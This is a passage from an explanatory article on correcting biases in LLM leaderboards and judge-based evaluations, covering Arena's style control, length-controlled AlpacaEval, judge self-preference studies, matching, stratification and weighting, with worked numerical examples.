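| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

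Length still has by far the largest coefficient, and emojis make almost no difference. With the wider set of controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the coefficients, taken at face value, imply that changing an answer's tone from neutral to very positive would raise its win rate from 50% to only about 51%. The rest of the advantage probably comes from other differences between the answers, such as their length or the ability of the models that write cheerfully.

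Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some visitors ask the model to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me". Subtracting the effect of tone on those prompts could penalise a model for doing what the user wanted.

### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena appears to use style control by default for ordinary chat. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an August 2025 exception for models that search the web. Arena had noticed that style affected those votes differently, so it made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores that leaderboard's default while it studied the matter.

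Arena added two further terms in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new kind of battle. Since March, the site had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. On the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, the regression now has a term for each bias.

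The terms for an answer's position on the screen and its match with earlier replies are easier to justify than style control. Position has nothing to do with an answer's quality, and a person who starts a new conversation gets no benefit from a match with earlier replies.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions. In the version Dubois and colleagues studied, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. The original designers did not control for length because, in the data they analysed, people tended to prefer longer answers, as the judge did. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

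The 2024 method predicts the judge's verdict on model m against baseline b, for instruction x, from three terms:

P(m beats b) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

model term = θm − θb

length term = φm × tanh[(length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / standard deviation of this difference]

instruction term = (ψm − ψb) × γx

The model term is the usual gap between two scores. In the length term, tanh limits the scaled length difference to between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. Each model has its own length coefficient φm, whereas Arena uses one for all models.

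In the instruction term, γx is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψm − ψb is how strongly m's chance of winning depends on that difficulty. Difficulty doesn't cancel here as it does in the Rasch model, because the baseline may, for example, be much better at code than at other tasks. Dubois and colleagues include this term to make the other estimates more precise. They estimate the difficulties from all the models together, then fit the remaining coefficients for one model at a time, so that adding a model doesn't change the existing results.

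To get the adjusted figure, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of σ(θm − θb + (ψm − ψb) × γx)

The length-adjusted win rate is the predicted win rate if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and two models' win rates against each other still add up to 100%.

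Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking six models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Without the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. The adjustment narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% after adjustment. Some of the judge's preference for length may have remained, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

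The adjustment moved the same older GPT-4 up 20 places, the largest rise among the leading models. Its standard answers were about half as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral fine-tuned by the company Snorkel gave answers more than twice as long as that GPT-4's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Dubois and colleagues raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the difference) by subtracting GPT-4 Turbo's entire preference for longer answers. Arena did not yet control for style, so its ranking still included people's own preference for longer answers. The better match therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did, but it gives no reason to remove people's own preference. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge in place of people should ideally subtract only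 the amount by which the judge's preference for length exceeds people's.

### Formatting and waiting time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two replies without naming the models, one from the model they are already using and one from another. Replies that were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while replies that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

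Showdown's regression includes the differences in token count, number of formatting elements and loading time, as well as a term for whichever model was already in the conversation. Users preferred longer answers, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, slower replies. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

With all these controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, mainly because both wrote long answers. GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second to seventh with a control for loading time alone, but came third with all the controls.

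Loading time raises the same difficulty as length. A model that reasons for longer may give a better answer, but it also keeps the user waiting. Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If the regression attributes part of that improvement to the wait, controlling for loading time removes some of the measured benefit of reasoning.

The case for adjusting is stronger for formatting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface Scale AI used, and Scale AI showed it to users unchanged. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. A company that formats the model's output itself would learn more from the adjusted rank, because the missing headings and lists are easy to add.

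### When one model always writes more

Adjusting for length requires overlap, meaning that each model must sometimes write answers about as long as its opponent's. If one model's answers are always longer, the adjusted win rate is extrapolated beyond the data.

The result then depends heavily on the shape of the curve. For example, a model's answers might be longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation of the length difference on half of the prompts, where it wins 60% of the time, and by three on the other half, where it wins 65%. Two curves can fit these win rates exactly and still predict different winners at equal length. If the log-odds rise with length in a straight line, the model's predicted win rate at equal length is 57%. If they follow the tanh curve that AlpacaEval uses, which is steepest near zero, it is 43%.

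A single length coefficient for all models, as on Arena, is more stable than separate ones because it is estimated from votes on every model. But the evaluator then has to assume that extra length has the same effect for every model, which is doubtful if some models use the extra words for explanation and others for padding.

Poor overlap also makes an adjusted ranking easier to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues cut each of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the original answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The ordinary win rate for the resulting set was 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Adding a penalty on large values of φm reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

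An evaluator can create overlap in length by asking the model for shorter and longer answers. The adjusted figure is then based on some data, although a model told to be brief may behave differently from the one people normally use. Comparing only answers of similar length avoids the extrapolation, but it too works only if such pairs exist.

### Does comparing answers side by side magnify style?

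The evaluation format may itself make style matter more. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges in the usual pairwise format and in a pointwise format, where the judge scores each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer wins.

In each of 319 pairs from the LLMBar dataset, one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks good. GPT-4o-mini identified the right answer 78% of the time when it scored the two separately, and 63% to 68% of the time when it compared them directly, depending on whether it explained its reasoning first. On 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, its direct comparisons agreed with people about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for separate scores. Seeing both answers seems to help the judge unless one of them looks better than it is.

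Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws in the worse answer but chose it anyway. When GPT-4o-mini analysed each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy rose back to 78% on the deceptive pairs and was 64% on the ordinary ones.

A later experiment with other judges supports the finding. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the one the judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The three kinds of rewriting had nearly equal effects.

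The contrast between 35% and 9% may overstate the effect of style. The rewriting may have improved some answers, and separate scores may be less sensitive to real differences as well as superficial ones. In another test, where both answers followed all the formatting instructions, Tripathi and colleagues found that separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise verdicts tied in 2% to 7%. Those ties were correct, but a method that often ties will also reverse its verdict less often.

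*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise found that two GPT judges picked winners between answers they scored almost equally, and often picked a different winner when the comparison was repeated. This instability adds noise, whereas a preference for assertive or wordy answers favours particular models. None of these experiments used human judges, so they can't show whether Arena's visitors would give less weight to style if they rated one answer at a time.

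### Do the rankings still follow accuracy?

Style can change many verdicts without changing a ranking much. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) checked this on five benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They converted the benchmarks into questions that models answer in their own words, and five LLM judges compared the answers of between 10 and 27 models. Remeli and Hardt then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with one based on accuracy.

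The rank correlation was above 0.9. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for style and for the judges' preference for their own answers made little difference.

In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. Remeli and Hardt found that judges relied on superficial cues here. Even so, a ranking based only on these verdicts put about 84% of the pairs of models in order of accuracy (a Kendall correlation of 0.68), compared with 90% for a ranking based on all comparisons (a correlation of about 0.8). More accurate models apparently also write answers that judges prefer for other reasons.

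Repetition was one such cue. When a model got stuck repeating the same text, its chance of winning fell from 81% to 29%. The effect disappeared when only one of the two answers was right. Repetitive text is also worse for human readers, so adjusting for repetition would hide a real fault.

These results are compatible with the experiments on deceptive answers. Jeong and Tripathi and their colleagues used answers whose style gave a misleading impression of their quality, while Remeli and Hardt used answers as the models wrote them. A ranking can follow accuracy as long as better models also tend to write answers that look better. If a developer trained a weak model to imitate the style of a strong one, the connection between style and accuracy would weaken, and judges who share a taste for that style would all overrate the weak model.

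Remeli and Hardt could check the rankings only because their questions had right answers, which also gave the judges a firmer basis than style for their decisions. A condolence letter can't be scored for accuracy, and its tone may be most of what the user asked for.

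## What do matched comparisons show?

Matching means comparing only cases that are alike on chosen covariates. Unlike the regressions that Arena and AlpacaEval use to adjust for length, it doesn't require a formula for how a covariate changes the verdict. But there must be enough similar cases, and the evaluator has to decide which similarities matter.

### How to match comparisons

The earlier example in which models A and B were each compared with model C 1,000 times shows how the procedure works. A did better than B on both easy and hard prompts, but B led overall, 66% to 44%, because most of its prompts were easy.

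The evaluator first chooses the covariates, here only difficulty. The evaluator needs to assign each covariate a value before the judge decides, because someone who knows the verdict may describe the prompt or the answers differently. In a comparison of models, the value should also be set before the models answer. This is possible for topic, language and a difficulty rating based on the prompt alone, but not for answer length.

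The evaluator next sets a maximum distance, which is how far apart two cases can be and still count as alike. If prompts are only classed as easy or hard, the maximum is zero, so easy prompts are matched only with easy prompts. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, the evaluator might allow a gap of 5 points. A smaller maximum makes the pairs more alike but leaves fewer of them.

The evaluator then pairs A's comparisons with B's, without looking at the verdicts. A has only 100 easy prompts and B only 100 hard ones, so there can be 100 pairs of each kind. If the evaluator draws at random from the larger groups, the expected results are:

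| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 80 wins in 100 | 40 wins in 100 | 120 wins in 200 (60%) |
| B against C | 70 wins in 100 | 30 wins in 100 | 100 wins in 200 (50%) |

A now leads by 10 percentage points. The evaluator checks the balance by comparing the covariates in the two matched groups. Easy prompts make up 50% of both, compared with 10% and 90% before. This check matters even when every pair is within the maximum distance. If A's prompt is a few points harder than B's in nearly every pair, the small differences add up to a bias against A. The balance of covariates that weren't used in the matching, such as language, is also worth checking.

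Finally, the evaluator reports what the matching discarded, here 1,600 of the 2,000 comparisons. The remaining 400 are split evenly between easy and hard prompts. That split doesn't affect the result here, because A leads by 10 points on both kinds. But if A led by 20 points on easy prompts and trailed by 10 on hard ones, it would lead by 5 points in the matched comparisons and trail by 7 on its original mix of prompts.

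### The same prompt for both models

The simplest match gives both models the same prompt, as every preference comparison does by design. When judges score each answer separately, the evaluator can use the same prompts for both models or different ones, and the choice affects how precisely the scores measure the difference between the models.

Suppose each model answers n prompts. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of the two models' scores, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores on the same prompt. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

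different prompts: (σA² + σB²) / n

same prompts: (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / n

If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, using the same n prompts for both halves the variance of the difference between their mean scores, from 0.5/n to 0.25/n. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error of a 95% confidence interval shrinks from 4.4 to 3.1 percentage points. An evaluator who used different prompts for each model would need 2,000 per model to get the same margin of error.

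*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves that pairing scores from human judges reduces the variance by twice the covariance of the scores divided by the number of prompts. The covariance is usually positive because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) says to expect this even with unrelated models and recommends pairing wherever practical, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) attributes the gain specifically to correlation between the average scores that each model would get on a question if it answered many times, since the random variation between attempts doesn't cancel.

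The gain from pairing varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures how much accuracy changes when the same images are altered. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* also finds that pairing helps less when evaluators supplement a few human scores with many automatic ones. An automatic metric usually predicts the score of a single answer better than the difference between two answers, so it helps less in a paired design.

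Pairing can increase precision without reducing bias. If both sets of prompts are random samples from the same population, the expected difference between the models is the same with or without pairing. Pairing removes bias only when the models would otherwise have received different kinds of prompt, as they do when a router chooses which model answers each prompt.

Pairing also doesn't correct for a biased judge. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge's preference for one model's style adds 4 percentage points to its average score. With 1,000 prompts and an observed difference of exactly 4 points, the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4 without pairing and from 0.9 to 7.1 with it. Only the paired interval excludes zero, so the paired comparison wrongly finds that one model is significantly better.

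### Do judges favour their own answers?

LLM judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models. This tendency, called self-preference, could raise the judge's own model on a leaderboard. But a strong model might choose its own answers because they are better, so researchers need to know how the same judge treats equally good answers from other models.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to test when a judge's preference for its own answers was justified. The questions came from a set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, including GPT-4o, which makes the judges' results easier to compare.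 Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if it chose a different answer each time, the pair counted as a tie.

Models that did better on the tests chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tests). They also identified the right answer more often when exactly one was right (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). In the mathematics pairs where one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified.

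A figure of 97% doesn't rule out bias, though. If a judge's own answer is the right one in 95% of the pairs where only one answer is right, a judge that always chose its own answer would be correct in 95% of those pairs without reading either answer. Bias is easier to see in the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of such pairs in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones, although the pattern was less clear for code.

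Even these cases don't isolate self-preference, because they all come from questions that the judge got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one.

### A control group of other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control group to separate these explanations. They started with prompts on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer from another model. For each prompt, they found other models whose answers were also wrong or worse than the reference. The judge then compared one of these answers with the same reference, so it had no answer of its own to favour.

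The two comparisons share a prompt, a reference answer and a correct verdict, but differ in who wrote the worse answer. For each prompt, the measure of self-preference is

Δ = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

If several models had suitable answers, the second term is the average over all of them. Roytburg and colleagues read the probabilities from the judge's output instead of counting its votes, and averaged them over both orders of the answers. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance and another model's wrong answer a 45% chance, its self-preference is 5 points, compared with 50 under the earlier measure.

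A paired t-test then checks whether the average of Δ over N prompts is above zero:

t = average Δ / √(variance of Δ / N)

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies of self-preference, including Chen and colleagues', using 16 models and 9 datasets. The datasets covered mathematics, code, general knowledge, reading comprehension, translation, truthfulness, general instructions and two collections of news articles to summarise. For tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which answer was better. This excludes the judge's own vote, but the other models may have their own biases.

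The table gives some of the results. The third column is the average probability the judge assigned to its own worse answers, and the fourth is how far this exceeded the probability it assigned to other models' worse answers.

| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Excess over control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
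| Gemma-2-9B | General knowledge | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge assessed other models' answers. After controlling for this, only 51% of the experiments still showed statistically significant self-preference.

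Judges differ widely in how much their self-preference falls, which the average doesn't show. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers other models' worse answers to its own. If one judge's self-preference falls by 60% and another's by 120%, the average reduction is 90%, although the first judge keeps 40% of its original preference.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to evaluator uncertainty, where judges' votes are uncertain on questions they can't answer. They found that a judge's votes were about as uncertain when it assessed another model's answer as when it assessed its own, which supports this explanation. However, the control would give the same result for a judge that was confidently mistaken. If a judge wrongly gets 12 as the answer to a problem, it will favour any solution that ends in 12, whichever model wrote it. The 89.6% is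 therefore better evidence that authorship has little effect than that uncertainty is the cause.

### The self-preference that remains

Some judges still favoured themselves considerably. On the general knowledge test, 7 of the 11 judges had a significant excess over the control, and Llama-3.3-70B and the bigger Qwen models had the largest excesses. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have led these models to prefer particular styles of argument.

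The effect on a leaderboard is smaller than these figures, because they apply only to prompts on which the judge's own answer is worse. If the judge's answer is worse on 20% of prompts and the excess is 20 points, self-preference adds 4 points to the model's overall win rate. The test doesn't measure any self-preference on prompts where the judge's own answer is as good or better.

The remaining excess might also come from differences that the matching missed. One wrong solution may contain a slip in the last line, while another may make no sense from the start. A strong model's mistakes are probably more plausible than a weak model's, so a strong judge could prefer its own wrong answers because they are more plausible. That would produce an excess for the strongest judges in particular, which matches the results. GPT-4's negative figures on news summaries could arise similarly if the other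 models' summaries were worse than the reference but better than GPT-4's.

Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter matches on the three tests with answer keys. One used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and the other used only the two models whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. The next table shows the average excess, in percentage points, for the three judges with the largest values under at least one method.

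| Judge | All matches | Same mistake | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

They regard the results as consistent across methods. That is fair for the 11 judges as a group, since most stayed near zero, but individual judges' figures moved by up to 10 points. When the control answers came from the two closest models, only Qwen2.5-72B's excess was more than two standard errors above zero. Stricter matching also leaves less data, so these estimates are less precise. Some samples were already small because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's result for mathematics is based on 20 prompts.

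The control also changes the evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the control, reasoning had inconsistent effects. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's excess rose from 9 to 19 points when it reasoned first, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −3 to 18. On the general knowledge test, the excess fell for all five judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested with and without reasoning. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall without reducing its bias towards its own answers.

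### Matching answers by length

Evaluators can also match answers by length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with AdapAlpaca, a modified version of AlpacaEval that has five reference answers to each instruction instead of one. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the five answers in different length ranges: up to 200 words, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000. AdapAlpaca compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range.

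Writing new references avoids discarding answers that have no match. However, the length ranges are so wide that a 20-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same one, so the longer answer can still have a large advantage.

To test the method, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers, for detailed answers, and for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical ("quality enhancement"). GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers, and 25 people who worked with language models voted on the same comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat the reference answers.

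| Prompt style | Standard references: people | Standard references: LLM judge | Standard references: length-controlled | Matched references: people | Matched references: LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge's win rates were within about 1 point of people's. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates differed by 7 to 24 points from people's votes on the standard references. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable.

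The regression estimates what would happen at equal length, so people's votes on the matched pairs are a fairer standard for judging it than the one used in this comparison. Measured against those votes, the regression was off by 5.6 points for concise answers, 1.9 for detailed ones and 9.5 for quality enhancement. It still did worse than matching, but by much less than before.

For other models the gap could be wider. People preferred Llama 3 70B's concise answers to matched references only 7% of the time, while the length-controlled win rate was 26%. But the two methods measure different things, because AdapAlpaca measures how a model does at the length it chose, not at the length of the standard reference.

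The human votes also weaken the case for removing the effect of length at all. On the standard references, the judge's unadjusted win rates were within about 5 points of the human win rates, and people preferred GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers far more often than its concise ones. People therefore shared most of the judge's apparent preference for length.

AdapAlpaca can show how much of an improvement depends on length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to make answers longer. It raised the average answer length of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model from 184 to 267 words. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the standard references, and by 7.0 against references of similar length. For the two smaller versions, matching the length reduced the gain from 6.5 to 5.1 points and from 4.7 to 3.2 points.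 The three models therefore kept between about two thirds and five sixths of their gains.

### When the length reflects the quality

Length matching compares models against different reference answers, depending on how long their own answers are. In Hu and colleagues' data, the shortest reference answers beat AlpacaEval's standard answers 21% of the time, while those of 600–800 words won 71%. A model that writes 150 words per answer is therefore compared against much weaker answers than one that writes 700. If both win half of their matched comparisons, they are equally good relative to GPT-4 Turbo at their own lengths. Ranking them by these win rates would treat them as equal, even though users would probably prefer the longer answers.

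Matching on length can even reverse a result, because length can be a consequence of quality. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems and explains each solution at length. On the other 10%, it gives a short answer that doesn't help. Model B always writes short answers and solves 60% of problems, independently of A. If a solution always beats a failure and other pairs count as ties, A wins

0.9 × 0.4 × 100% + (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) × 50% = 65%

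An evaluator who keeps only the pairs of similar length will discard every problem that A solved. A failed in all the remaining pairs, so it loses whenever B succeeds, and its win rate is 20%. These pairs match perfectly on length and would pass a balance check. A reader could detect the problem only from the share of cases discarded, which is 90%.

Matching on the prompt's topic or difficulty doesn't carry this risk as long as the evaluator measures them without looking at the answers. Roytburg and colleagues' control group does match on a consequence of quality, since it includes only answers that lost to the reference. That suits their question of how a judge treats bad answers, but it would make no sense for ranking the models that wrote them.

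### Reversing which answer is longer

When one kind of answer is almost always longer, researchers can change the answers instead of matching them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench* with 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments or analysing a contract. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for more or less depth, precision and nuance to produce answers at three levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate. Practising lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

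The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers might have been choosing length, quality or both. Yang and colleagues checked whether the lawyers preferred the longer answer more often when the difference in length was large, and found no clear trend. The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 66% in the quarter with the largest. But this check would miss an effect of length if people respond mainly to which answer is longer and not to how much longer it is.

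They then reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers judged altered versions of pairs they had judged before, 300 in all. Comparing each new verdict with the same lawyer's earlier one keeps differences between lawyers and between tasks from distorting the results.

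| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer preferred, before | Excellent answer preferred, after | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The excellent answers went from winning most comparisons to losing most of them. To estimate how much of their original lead went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

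win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Of the original lead of 20.3 points, 13.3 points (L), or about 66%, were associated with length, and the remaining 7.0 points (Q) were not. Under the model, the excellent answer would have won 57% of the time if the two answers had been equally long. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the lead not associated with length.

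Yang and colleagues warn that this calculation doesn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and risks, which would give the lawyers good reason to prefer it. Rewriting an analysis to meet a word target may also have changed its quality in other ways.

Such changes would alter the estimates. Suppose the extra space let the model add analysis worth 5 percentage points in the second round, apart from any effect of length. The drop of 26.7 points would then equal 2L + 5, so L would be about 10.8 points and Q about 9.5. Length would account for 53% of the original lead instead of 66%. If the extra words had instead made the new answers repetitive, the true effect of length would be larger than the estimate.

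As a control, the lawyers could also have judged new versions of the weaker answers written at their original length. This would have shown how much verdicts change just because the text is new or the lawyer is judging the task a second time. To separate length from substance, researchers could ask a lawyer to list the legal points in each answer, then compare long and short versions that make the same points.

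## How do stratification and weighting correct a ranking?

Stratification divides the comparisons into groups of similar prompts, called strata, and compares the models within each group. Weighting keeps all the comparisons together but counts some more than others. Neither has to discard any comparisons, whereas matching dropped 1,600 of 2,000 to correct the ranking of models A and B.

In that example, A beat model C on 80 of 100 easy prompts and 360 of 900 hard ones, while B beat C on 630 of 900 easy prompts and 30 of 100 hard ones. Pooling the votes put B ahead, with a 66% win rate against C to A's 44%.

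### Standardising to one mix of prompts

Standardisation takes each model's win rate in each stratum and averages the rates with the same weights for every model. If easy and hard prompts count equally, the results are

A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

B: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

These figures estimate how often each model would beat C if half of the prompts were easy. The evaluator chooses the weights, which are part of the estimand. With one easy prompt in ten, the rates would be 44% for A and 34% for B. With nine in ten, they would be 76% and 66%. A's lead stays at 10 points only because it is the same in both strata. HUMAINE's census weights are also a form of standardisation, by type of voter instead of type of prompt.

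The 95% margin of error on A's lead is about 6.4 points, compared with 8.9 points for the 400 matched comparisons. The unadjusted gap has a margin of only 4.3 points, but it estimates the wrong quantity.

### Weighting by inverse probability

Inverse-probability weighting weights each vote by 1 divided by the probability that the model would take part in a comparison on that kind of prompt. A took part in 100 of the 1,000 comparisons on easy prompts, a probability of 0.1, and in 900 of the 1,000 on hard prompts, a probability of 0.9. Each of A's easy votes therefore counts 10 times and each of its hard votes 1.11 times. The weights are reversed for B.

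A: (80 × 10 + 360 × 1.11) / (100 × 10 + 900 × 1.11) = 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%

B: (630 × 1.11 + 30 × 10) / (900 × 1.11 + 100 × 10) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%

After weighting, each model's votes represent 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard prompts, the same mix as in all 2,000 comparisons. The weighted result equals the standardised result only because that mix is half easy. To estimate win rates for another mix, the evaluator multiplies each weight by its stratum's share of the new mix divided by its share of the old one.

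With two strata and the same target mix, standardisation and weighting are the same calculation. They differ when there are too many kinds of prompt to count separately, because the analyst then has to model the verdict for standardisation or the choice of pair for weighting.

The drawback of weighting is that a few votes can dominate. A's 100 easy votes determine half of its weighted win rate. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For A it is

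2,000² / (100 × 10² + 900 × 1.11²) = 360

A's 1,000 votes therefore carry roughly as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

### A single odds ratio from several strata

Bradley-Terry scores are on the log-odds scale, so an evaluator may prefer to compare A and B by an odds ratio. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to pool odds ratios across strata in 1959. Let a and b be A's wins and losses against C in a stratum, c and d B's wins and losses, and n the total number of comparisons. The pooled odds ratio is

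OR = (sum of a × d / n) / (sum of b × c / n)

| | a | b | c | d | a × d / n | b × c / n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 80 | 20 | 630 | 270 | 21.6 | 12.6 |
| Hard prompts | 360 | 540 | 30 | 70 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| Sum | | | | | 46.8 | 28.8 |

The result is 46.8 / 28.8 = 1.63, so A's odds of beating C are 1.63 times B's. Ignoring the strata gives (440 × 340) / (560 × 660) = 0.40, which favours B. The logarithm of 1.63 is 0.49, and a gap of that size between their Bradley-Terry scores predicts that A would beat B 62% of the time.

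Mantel-Haenszel pooling assumes that the odds ratio is the same in every stratum and estimates that single value. Here the stratum odds ratios are close, at 1.71 for easy prompts and 1.56 for hard ones, and the pooled figure averages them with weights of 44% and 56%. Those weights come from the vote counts and don't correspond to any mix of prompts that a reader might choose. If A were ahead on easy prompts and behind on hard ones, a single odds ratio would hide the difference.

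The standardised win rates of 60% and 50% also give an odds ratio, (60/40) / (50/50) = 1.5. This is smaller than 1.63, but both figures are correct. Mixing prompts with high and low win rates moves the overall odds ratio towards 1, even if both models receive the same mix. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. A leaderboard that adjusts for difficulty will therefore tend to show slightly wider gaps in Bradley-Terry scores, even with no confounding to remove.

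### How fine should the strata be?

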